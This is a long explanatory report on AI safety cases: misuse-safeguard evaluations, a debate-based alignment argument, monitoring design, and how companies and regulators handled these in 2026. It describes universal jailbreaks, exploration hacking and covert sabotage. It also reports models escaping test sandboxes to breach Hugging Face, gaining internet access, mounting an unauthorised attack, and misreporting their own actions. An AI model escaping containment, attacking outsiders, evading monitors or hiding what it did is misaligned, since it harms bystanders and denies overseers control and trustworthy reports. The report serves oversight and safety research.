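AISI's example for the middle stage is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which it wrote with researchers from Redwood Research, the research programme MATS and MIT. AISI wrote it because, as its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains, companies were testing their safeguards but had no agreed way to decide whether a result was good enough.

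The hypothetical developer already knows that its model could help someone cause large-scale harm. Unlike the cyber template, its safety case claims that the model, with safeguards, stays within a numerical limit on the expected harm it adds, measured for example in deaths or dollars a year.

Three claims support this conclusion:

- The model can raise the risk above the limit in only one way, by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
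- That risk stays below the limit while the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its policies.
- The developer keeps the safeguards in place.

A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and uses separate classifiers to check its inputs and outputs. The developer also verifies users' identities, bans those who keep making suspicious requests, pays people who report jailbreaks, and updates its defences every 24 hours.

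### Measuring the barrier

Experts write a set of harmful requests covering each stage of the route to harm. They keep the set from the people who build the safeguards, who might otherwise tune the safeguards to the test. A red team then tries to get answers from the safeguarded model, and the developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). The results give a curve for each red team member showing how many requests they fulfilled in a given time.

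Banning testers' accounts would disrupt the test, because they would spend their time getting new ones. The developer therefore lets them continue, tells them when they would have been banned, and adds the estimated time needed to get a new account to the time they have spent. A separate red team makes that estimate.

With daily updates, a tester who found a jailbreak in the morning could work through the whole set of requests before the next update, whereas a novice could use only a few answers a day. In the example, the developer therefore updates the defences after every three fulfilled requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first.

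The testers must be at least as good as real novices and must want to succeed. The researchers suggest hiring skilled contractors who own no shares in the company and paying them a bonus for beating the safeguards. Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them to cover longer efforts.

### From effort to expected harm

The developer now has to work out how many people the barrier would stop. The uplift model calculates the expected damage per year as

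R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, p(t) the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) the distribution of the time people are willing to spend. The developer calculates R with no model available and again with the protected model. The difference is the uplift, which has to stay below the limit. (The paper's formula for the first case contains the success curve for the unprotected model, evidently a misprint.)

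Experts estimate most of these quantities, and the red team's results enter through

p_post( r/Q + E(r) ) = p_pre( r/Q ).

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the rate at which a novice would make them without safeguards, and E(r) is the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. The equation assumes that a novice makes the same progress with safeguards as without them, but takes longer.

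The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that novices would make 20 requests a month, that the red team needs a day for each request, and that the risk of bans adds another half a day to each. The requests then take 30 extra days, so a month's progress takes two months. A novice who spends six months with the protected model gets as far as one who spends three with the unprotected model. Suppose also that ten novices try each year and that each success does $200 million of damage.

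| Time spent | Share of novices | Chance of success with no model | With the unprotected model | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 60% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| 6 months | 30% | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| 12 months | 10% | 4% | 20% | 10% |
| Expected damage per year | | $14 million | $148 million | $56 million |

The last figure comes from

10 × $200 million × (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.10) = $56 million.

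The model would add $42 million of harm a year with its safeguards and $134 million without them, on top of the $14 million that would have happened anyway. If the limit on added harm is $50 million a year, the developer may release the model only with its safeguards.

The equation underestimates risk when safeguards are very strong. If getting each request past them took ten and a half days, a novice who spent a year would make only six weeks' progress and have a 1% chance of success, compared with 4% without the model. A sensible attacker would stop using the model, so the developer should never let the estimated risk fall below the figure for no model.

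### After release

Far more people can look for jailbreaks once a model is public, so the developer releases it only if the estimated risk is below the limit, keeps the red team working afterwards, and corrects any predicted breach within a month. The correction could be a better safeguard or, in an extreme case, restricted access.

To check whether a month is fast enough, the researchers simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. They assumed that someone releases a universal jailbreak, a simple method that makes the model answer any harmful request. Novices already partway through an attempt then progress faster but still need time to finish. With the example's settings, the risk crossed the limit after three months, leaving the developer two months to spare.

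The one-month deadline and the settings are examples. If a jailbreak let someone cause great harm within a few days, a month would be far too long, and the researchers leave such fast threats as an open problem.

### The assumptions that carry the most weight

The uplift model assumes that a novice needs at least two weeks to succeed. This assumption may suit a slow project such as developing a pathogen, which the paper mentions in its evidence, but it looks doubtful for cyberattacks in 2026. GPT-6 Astra took only 41 hours to complete its browser attack in OpenAI's laboratory, and a novice would probably take longer, but perhaps not two weeks.

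The limit to novices is just as important. A model that finds new flaws in browsers could also help professional criminals and governments, who have more skill, money and patience than the novices the red team is meant to represent. A developer would need separate arguments to cover these groups.

The number of attempts also matters. The uplift model keeps it fixed, but more people might try if an AI model could help them, and no red team can measure that increase. If five more novices a year tried in the invented example, the expected damage would rise to $84 million and the uplift to $70 million, well above the limit.

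The safety case also assumes that the model will behave in use as it does in tests. This is partly because the model can't cause large-scale harm by itself, and because models do not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. These are also inability claims, and the cyber results of 2026 weaken at least the first. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests for signs that models were underperforming on purpose and found none, but in a few cases a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently.

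The researchers call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They admit that some of its assumptions are false, but say a developer can choose cautious parameter values. Too much caution, however, can burden companies unnecessarily.

### How safeguards have held up

In December 2025 AISI reported that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The forbidden information these attacks obtained was almost as accurate as what an unprotected model of similar ability would give. But safeguards were improving. When AISI tested two models released six months apart on requests related to biological misuse, its experts broke the earlier one in 10 minutes with a method that was already public. They needed more than seven hours to break the later one and had to invent a new attack.

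Biology is among the best-defended subjects. AISI usually found it much easier to get past safeguards in other subjects, and some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. More capable models weren't reliably better protected. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Protection seems to depend mostly on how much effort a company puts into it.

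Cyber safeguards did no better in 2026. AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Penligent, a security vendor, says OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 reports universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of AISI's testing before release. OpenAI fixed the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones.

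A safeguards case claims only that misuse takes too much effort for most novices, so a successful jailbreak does not by itself refute it. The strength of the case depends on whether an attacker must make that effort once or for every request. In the invented example, a novice who spends a year loses about 180 days to the safeguards. A universal jailbreak that takes seven hours to develop removes nearly all of that delay. Even a novice who took 50 times as long as AISI's experts would need only 350 hours, or about nine working weeks, and someone who found the method online would need almost no time.

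The safety case therefore depends heavily on how quickly the developer finds and fixes each jailbreak. The example developer updates its defences daily, but it can fix only the jailbreaks it knows about. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours of expert work needed to jailbreak a model are now a less reliable measure of how strong its defences are. Tests of monitoring software can also mislead, as the Institute warned in November after a case study of one component of such tests.

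None of this applies to open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards. One alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI found that this worked on open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it.

Safeguards on leading models could still give defenders time to repair their systems in the months before similar abilities become cheap and widespread. A developer might be able to support that modest claim even if every safeguard eventually fails.

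### Training a model to be honest through debate

At the high stage, the model itself may be the adversary. AISI's control sketch argues that safeguards around the model can prevent harm even if the model works against them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) instead argues that training can make the model honest enough to trust with a particular job.

In the sketch's scenario, an AI company uses a model slightly better than humans to do AI research, and worries that it will sabotage the work, perhaps by inventing results. One copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another works in an offline datacentre for, say, 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, and the datacentre is then reset. The sketch deals mainly with the second copy.

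Normally a person rewards a model for good answers during training, but people may not be able to tell whether an answer from a superhuman model is good. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate as a solution in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. Each debater can expose the other's lies, so honesty should be the best strategy.

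Judges can't read every possible argument. If each claim rests on ten others and the argument is five levels deep, there are 100,000 paths through it. The debaters follow one path, and the judge rules only on its last step. If both debaters can foresee how every other path would go, the result should match that of a debate that covered them all.

Buhl and colleagues' safety case needs four claims:

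| Claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the debaters to play close to their best | Scores stop improving, and a proof that such play is achievable | The model may avoid good strategies on purpose |
| Debaters who play that well are rarely wrong | A proof that debate matches the complete argument, and tests of the judges | Flaws that nobody can find, and judges' shared biases |
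| The error rate stays low in use | Training continues | Someone has to show that updates come often enough |
| So few errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome | Study of what the agent could do in the datacentre | It holds only where single mistakes do little damage |

### Why training has to continue

A model could debate honestly in training but behave differently once deployed, either because the work is unfamiliar or because it was pretending to be honest. The developer keeps using debate to check the model's answers and actions during deployment, and regularly retrains it with the same rewards. The finished paper gets a stricter check and must hold up in several debates.

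This can only correct a model after a mistake, so mistakes must be cheap. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions before the next retraining, and T the total number of decisions. With perfect rewards, the total loss compared with an honest model grows no faster than

ρ k √T.

Going from 100 decisions to 10,000 multiplies this bound by ten, so the bound on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. With imperfect rewards, the bound gains a second term, ρε′T, where ε′ is the share of answers that are still wrong after training. That term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, and more training of the same kind doesn't remove it.

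For the last claim in the table, suppose the agent takes 200 actions in a run, 1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires ten bad ones. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of ten or more in one run is about 1 in 25,000. But a model trying to sabotage the research would not spread its bad actions at random. It could take none in most runs and ten or more in one, while keeping its average at 1%. Buhl and colleagues reset the datacentre to stop runs from coordinating, but recognise that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

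### What the debate argument still lacks

Buhl and colleagues consider the argument "not strong with current techniques". They call the lack of protection against exploration hacking a major gap. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For instance, a debater might never use a certain counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Its scores would level off as if it had learned everything, so the developer would need evidence that it had not avoided better arguments. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for getting that evidence, but no reliable method.

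Debaters may also win with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can find in a reasonable time. Buhl and colleagues hoped to solve this with a new form of debate, in which one system breaks a conclusion into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true. This method works only if small changes in those estimates don't change the final answer, which they did not yet know how to show. They also worried about biases that judges share, since random errors should cancel out over many debates but shared ones won't.

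Experiments had given only limited support for debate by 2025. Debate helped judges reach correct answers when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not reliably when judges and debaters had much the same information. The second situation is closer to the intended use, where the AI's advantage is skill. Most experiments also used simple debates about questions from the same reading-comprehension dataset.

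AISI has since backed more alignment research through its Alignment Project, which announced its first 60 grants and total funding of £27 million in February 2026. But no title or summary in AISI's blog index mentions a test of debate, so the main gaps probably remain.

The sketch also assumes that the setting is safe, because the agent can't leave the datacentre and can influence the outside world only through its papers. In October 2026 AISI published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack during AISI's own cyber testing. An agent that can reach outsiders is no longer in a setting where mistakes do little harm.

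## Who writes, reviews and acts on AI safety cases today?

AI companies do nearly all of the writing, reviewing and decision-making themselves. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI write the safety arguments for their own models, choose most of the reviewers and decide whether to go ahead. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". Outsiders have begun to examine some of the evidence, but a company can train or release a model without a regulator accepting its safety case.

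### Harm before release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks so that the test would show what they could do. The models escaped the isolated test environment, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains that Hugging Face also hosted the answers to the test.

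AISI's own cyber testing went wrong in a similar way when agents it was evaluating took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Handing a dangerous test to an outside body therefore doesn't remove the danger, and that body needs its own argument that the model can't escape the test environment.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the Hugging Face breach was like a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. A safety case for release alone would not have covered the breach, because the versions of the models involved were never available to the public. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, but required them during development only for models with "Critical" capability. OpenAI did not class any model as Critical for cybersecurity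 until September 2026, so the development requirement did not yet apply in July.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling the models "rogue". In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she argues that people are confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function in a system that was told to do the task and given the access to do it. If she is right, a safety case for testing should focus more on the task, the tools and the sandbox (the isolated environment in which a model runs) than on hidden aims. The people at Hugging Face would have needed the same protection whether or not she is right.

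OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to deploy. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. Lehane also describes a compulsory alignment test before more of OpenAI's staff could use GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had begun to ask for evidence before training a model and before using it internally, two decisions that the cyber template does not cover.

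### Anthropic's sketches and Risk Reports

In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for ASL-4, the fourth of the AI Safety Levels it uses to match protections to a model's capabilities. Its researchers used the same definition of a safety case as AISI and set out only the structure of the arguments. They thought a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages. They wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally ending in an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, but did not expect anyone to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world.

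By 2025 Anthropic's policy included something close to a safety case for misalignment. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a requirement to "develop an affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. High-risk cases went to Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board.

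Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026 and now plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports are meant to set out its threat models, evidence, protective measures and risk analysis, and to review its past decisions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz says the reports should also admit when a model is dangerous in absolute terms but adds little to the danger from competitors' models. This would help with the problem that every company can call its own contribution negligible while the total risk grows.

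A Risk Report differs from a safety case in what prompts it. Someone writes a safety case to support a decision about one system, while Anthropic writes Risk Reports on a schedule and covers its overall risk. At AISI's estimate that cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months, the length of task that the best models can handle grows by a factor of

2^(3/4.7) ≈ 1.6

in three months, and of about 2.4 in six. A report could be badly out of date before the next one is due unless Anthropic also updates it for each important new model.

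Under Anthropic's new policy, several parties can block a big advance in capabilities, including the chief executive, the board and the trust. The company promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews of its reports from outsiders. Mowshowitz regards the policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time, and concludes that everything depends on trusting the company. A nuclear licensee can also revise its safety case, but it can't change the conditions of its licence.

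### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind has published an argument about a named model, the stealth case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which outside reviewers could test. The company decides internally how to deal with a dangerous model. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company prepares a response plan, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" approve it. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes as examples Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

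These three councils all belong to the company whose product they judge. The wording joins them with "and/or", so an outsider can't tell which of them has to agree or whether one could overrule another.

### What OpenAI wants to show before training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, but describes this goal as an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability.

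The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to models that staff or customers already use. The Indian Express describes three main technical parts.

**Alignment.** Models sometimes earn a reward by exploiting a flaw in a training task, which teaches them to do it again. This is called reward hacking. OpenAI wants AI agents and people to search the training tasks for such flaws, and wants graders, the programs that score the model's work, to penalise attempts to exploit them. Developers should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which training has to stop.

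Graders should not see the model's written reasoning. A grader that punished suspicious reasoning could teach the model to leave it out, and a monitor that reads the same text would then find nothing.

To test containment, the developer should attack its own sandbox before the model does. OpenAI suggests using checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) to look for ways out. The tests should cover every service the model can reach, such as a stored copy of web pages, because a service that looks harmless may provide a route to the internet.

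**Monitoring.** OpenAI wants live monitoring that catches nearly all misaligned actions (high recall). An alert should reach someone on duty and automatically pause the run before the agents do harm. Developers should store the agents' transcripts so that nobody, including the agents, can alter them.

Raising a monitor's recall also tends to increase false alarms. Suppose a training run involves a million actions, ten of them misaligned, and the monitor catches 95% of those but also flags one harmless action in a thousand. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms and nine or ten real ones. Pausing the run for each alarm would make training almost impossible.

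OpenAI's system, as Help Net Security describes it, has a second stage in which automated investigators look at the flagged actions. If they dismiss 99% of the false alarms and keep 95% of the real ones, people have to deal with about ten false alarms and nine real ones. But two stages that each catch 95% catch only

0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90

of the misaligned actions between them. A safety case would have to justify the figure for the whole system, and a good result for the first stage alone would be misleading.

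Mowshowitz outlines the rest of OpenAI's guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Before a run, staff should write dissents in which they imagine that the run has gone wrong and ask why. The research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist should approve the run. The company should list the remaining risks and be able to pause a run and return to an earlier version. It should also investigate the root cause of each incident and disclose what happened.

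He considers the list far better than current practice, but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if the safeguards stop it. That seems right, because a company that recorded only successful escapes could conclude that its model was well behaved when the sandbox had stopped it from escaping.

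### From the training cluster to the customer

OpenAI covered the later stages in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November. It divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next one:

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxed systems with no live internet access | Sandboxing and monitoring |
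| Internal deployment | Staff can let it use the wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems | Alignment, controls on the system around the model, and live monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside OpenAI use it | Alignment and system controls carry more weight than in research |

The emphasis shifts because OpenAI doesn't yet know during training how well aligned a model is. It has to assume that the model might misbehave and make sure the model can do little harm. Later, the model needs access to real systems to be useful, so OpenAI must have better reasons to trust it.

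Sandboxing can also fail. On 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited internet access. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models test the sandbox by trying to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from.

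This is useful evidence, but only about the models tested. If the next model is more capable, its developer can't assume that it will also fail to get out. The inference resembles the one from easy attacks to hard ones in the cyber template, and it becomes less reliable as the gap between the models grows.

OpenAI has also built safety cases into the software that runs its research. Researchers must link any computing job that lets a model take actions to an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). A central service called Control Room gives the job an identification number, which the software running the model checks whenever the job requests more output. Output stops within 35 seconds if someone cancels the number, and every job stops if Control Room breaks down.

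People take much longer to respond than the software does. In August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a concern. Staff then had up to 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. A serious breach could therefore continue for about an hour before the 35 seconds began. The automatic pause in the September guidelines would remove most of that delay.

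Linking jobs to safety cases ensures that a document exists, but not that anyone has read it carefully. A company that approves large numbers of research jobs could easily produce the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod project. OpenAI's use of the term has also become looser. In September it described a full safety case as something to build towards, but by November it was approving documents under that name. An approved safety case at OpenAI may therefore be much less than the structured argument in AISI's definition.

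### Who can say no at OpenAI

The September guidelines give three senior people a say over training. Two of them, the research lead and the Chief Scientist, have research to deliver. In July, OpenAI also put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a new vice-president in charge of both research and safety. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, defends the change in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, saying that safety staff will have an earlier and more direct influence on important decisions.

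Chen has a point, because a reactor costs least to improve while it is still being designed. But influencing a design early and reviewing it independently are separate jobs. Someone who helped design a training run will find it harder to reject, and someone whose manager wants the run to succeed may find it even harder.

Two bodies sit above these staff: the internal Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI writes in its November post that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, but does not specify there which decisions must go to either. Mowshowitz would also require the board and ordinary technical staff to approve a run, so that the power to stop one does not lie at a single level of management.

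People at OpenAI do sometimes block a release. In September the company scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor in alignment tests. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Sam Altman, the chief executive, presented the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have served users well. That made the decision fairly easy, and a model that customers badly wanted and that failed only on safety would test the process better.

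### What outside reviewers have done

An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the three companies it covered had said only that they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. Outsiders have since examined one company's argument, Google DeepMind's stealth case, in detail. They found it weaker for real use than for the test tasks, a difference that a reader of the original argument might have missed.

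OpenAI has arranged a broader set of reviews. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four assessors that will work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and ask whether the safeguards would notice.
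- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings.

OpenAI describes this work as "complementing our safety cases". The assessors will examine claims that a safety case needs, but their job is not to accept or reject the case. Apollo's part comes closest to a review of an argument. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that it will assess:

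1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teams do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The third claim relies on the fourth, because a clean record means little if the monitors can't recognise an attempt. Suppose there is a 10% chance beforehand that models have tried to subvert their safeguards. If the monitors would have noticed with a probability of 90%, finding nothing reduces the chance to

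(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011,

or about 1%. If they would have noticed with a probability of only 30%, finding nothing reduces it to about 7%. Apollo could therefore help most by measuring how often the monitors miss an attempt, for instance by planting some.

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

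These terms protect Apollo's conclusions better than its evidence, so a reader may learn that Apollo was not convinced without being able to judge whether it should have been. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less access than Altman promised in September, when he matched Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors had published no findings when OpenAI announced the programme, and even a review that began that day would have run until mid-March 2027.

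### What the law requires

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require companies to describe how they manage risk. They do not require a safety case of the kind a nuclear licensee must produce.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the model for the other two. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the act lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. California has yet to decide how detailed a company's framework must be. If it asks for reasons as well as procedures, the frameworks could come to resemble safety cases. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

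In Europe, a company can follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), to satisfy both the code and the Californian law. The framework commits the company to record why it considers the severe risks from a model acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". OpenAI also treats the results of a single round of capability tests as a lower limit on what a model can do, which fits AISI's findings about larger computing budgets.

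This is the closest that company practice comes to a legally motivated safety case. It has a conclusion, reasons for it and conditions that would end its validity, but it does not require that a reader be able to trace the conclusion back to particular facts. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and a reviewer could disagree with such a judgement without being able to identify the step in dispute. The framework defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, but sets no maximum acceptable probability for it.

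The US government has shown it can delay a model without asking for a safety case. In June 2026 an executive order called for a system in which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that by August officials had used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days and had restricted the release of GPT-5.6 for two weeks. Officials had published no criteria, and the White House intended to keep the framework secret.

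De Mooy accepts that a government may reasonably check powerful models before release, but objects that a company can't prepare for a test whose standard it doesn't know. She points to export controls, where officials have long published technical thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while keeping their assessment methods classified. If the threshold were published, whoever writes a safety case would also know what its top-level claim has to be.

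Courts can act after something has gone wrong. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Florida's attorney general had already asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party approved its safeguards. If a court granted such an order, someone would have to decide what evidence was sufficient for approval.

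### The planned standards body

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Most other details come from unnamed sources. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or in early 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the companies first wanted federal oversight, and the body is reportedly modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves.

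*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by the journalist 李, gives the fullest account of what SAFA might do. SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should meet their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI, the American government's testing centre.

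None of these functions involves reviewing safety cases, but accredited auditors could review such cases against a common standard. Membership is a bigger difficulty. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects industry-wide coordination and wants each company to answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry also fear that three large companies will write rules that keep smaller competitors out.

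OpenAI's leaders have since proposed something closer to nuclear licensing. The Greek trade site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want every developer to prove that it has adequate safeguards before its models pass each of a series of capability limits. For the first limit, the proof would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. ONR's hold points work similarly, but ONR decides whether the company may continue. Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

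They would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. A developer could technically comply with such a rule with a model much more capable than its perplexity suggested.

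### The roles compared

| | British nuclear power | AISI's proposed process | Company practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | The licensee, with help from the people who run the plant | A writer, normally at the developer | The developer's own staff |
| Who reviews | Independent reviewers inside the licensee, then ONR's inspectors | A red team, which may come from outside | Mainly internal advisers and councils; outsiders examine selected arguments or claims |
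| Who can refuse | ONR, before construction, at hold points and during operation | The red team and the decision-maker | Senior managers and, at Anthropic, also the board and the trust; the US government has delayed some models |
| What is published | ONR's principles, guidance and annual reports | AISI's sketches and templates; companies might later publish their own cases in some form | Anthropic's Risk Reports, Google DeepMind's stealth case, and OpenAI's frameworks and guidelines |

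## How much of nuclear and aviation practice has carried over?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a March 2026 paper by Feakins and colleagues at the University of York, examines how AI developers and researchers use safety cases. Its main criticism is that they have borrowed the name and the diagrams, but much less of the work that older industries do to produce a safety case. The paper lists 13 documents as examples of the AI approach, including AISI's sketches and templates and the safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. None of the research on the list had passed formal peer review, which Feakins and colleagues attribute to the speed of the field.

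### Does the appeal to older industries hold?

Papers on AI safety cases usually begin by noting that nuclear power and aviation use them. Feakins and colleagues argue that this is a reason to use safety cases for AI only if developers also adopt the useful techniques from those industries. They say a developer that doesn't is just presenting evidence at release and should describe it that way.

The logic is sound, but it removes only one of the reasons for writing a safety case. Buhl and colleagues also argue that writing out an argument exposes its gaps, and that developers can choose whatever methods suit their system. Neither point depends on nuclear power having used safety cases. The older industries' record is also weaker support for safety cases than it appears. Ibrahim Habli, one of the three critics, co-wrote the 2021 review that called the evidence for their value "poor". A company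 that copied every nuclear technique would gain decades of experience of how safety cases go wrong, but it would still be using an unproven method.

### Safe by design, or safe because nobody found a fault?

Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases rely far too much on testing the finished model. The developer trains a model, looks for dangerous behaviour, finds none and concludes that the model is safe to release. Engineers also test an aircraft engine before it enters service, for example by firing birds into it, but that test is one step in a long argument based on decisions they made throughout the engine's design.

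A through-life case would also cover what the developer did earlier. It might explain why the developer removed certain material from the training data, or why managers approved a new type of model whose reasoning people can't read. After release, the developer would keep revising the case until it retired the model.

AISI's 2024 definition covered training, and Buhl and colleagues noted that a safety case could inform the decision to start a training run. But both the cyber template and the safeguards example begin with a finished model. OpenAI's training-stage documents of late 2026 fill part of this gap, though nobody outside the company can yet judge their quality.

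Feakins and colleagues also criticise *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety*, the paper by four AISI researchers, for seeming to imply that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture matter only for weak models. They think the opposite is more likely. The Nimrod example supports their view, since badly organised people failed to notice an obvious danger. A more capable model also gives a careless company more ways to cause harm.

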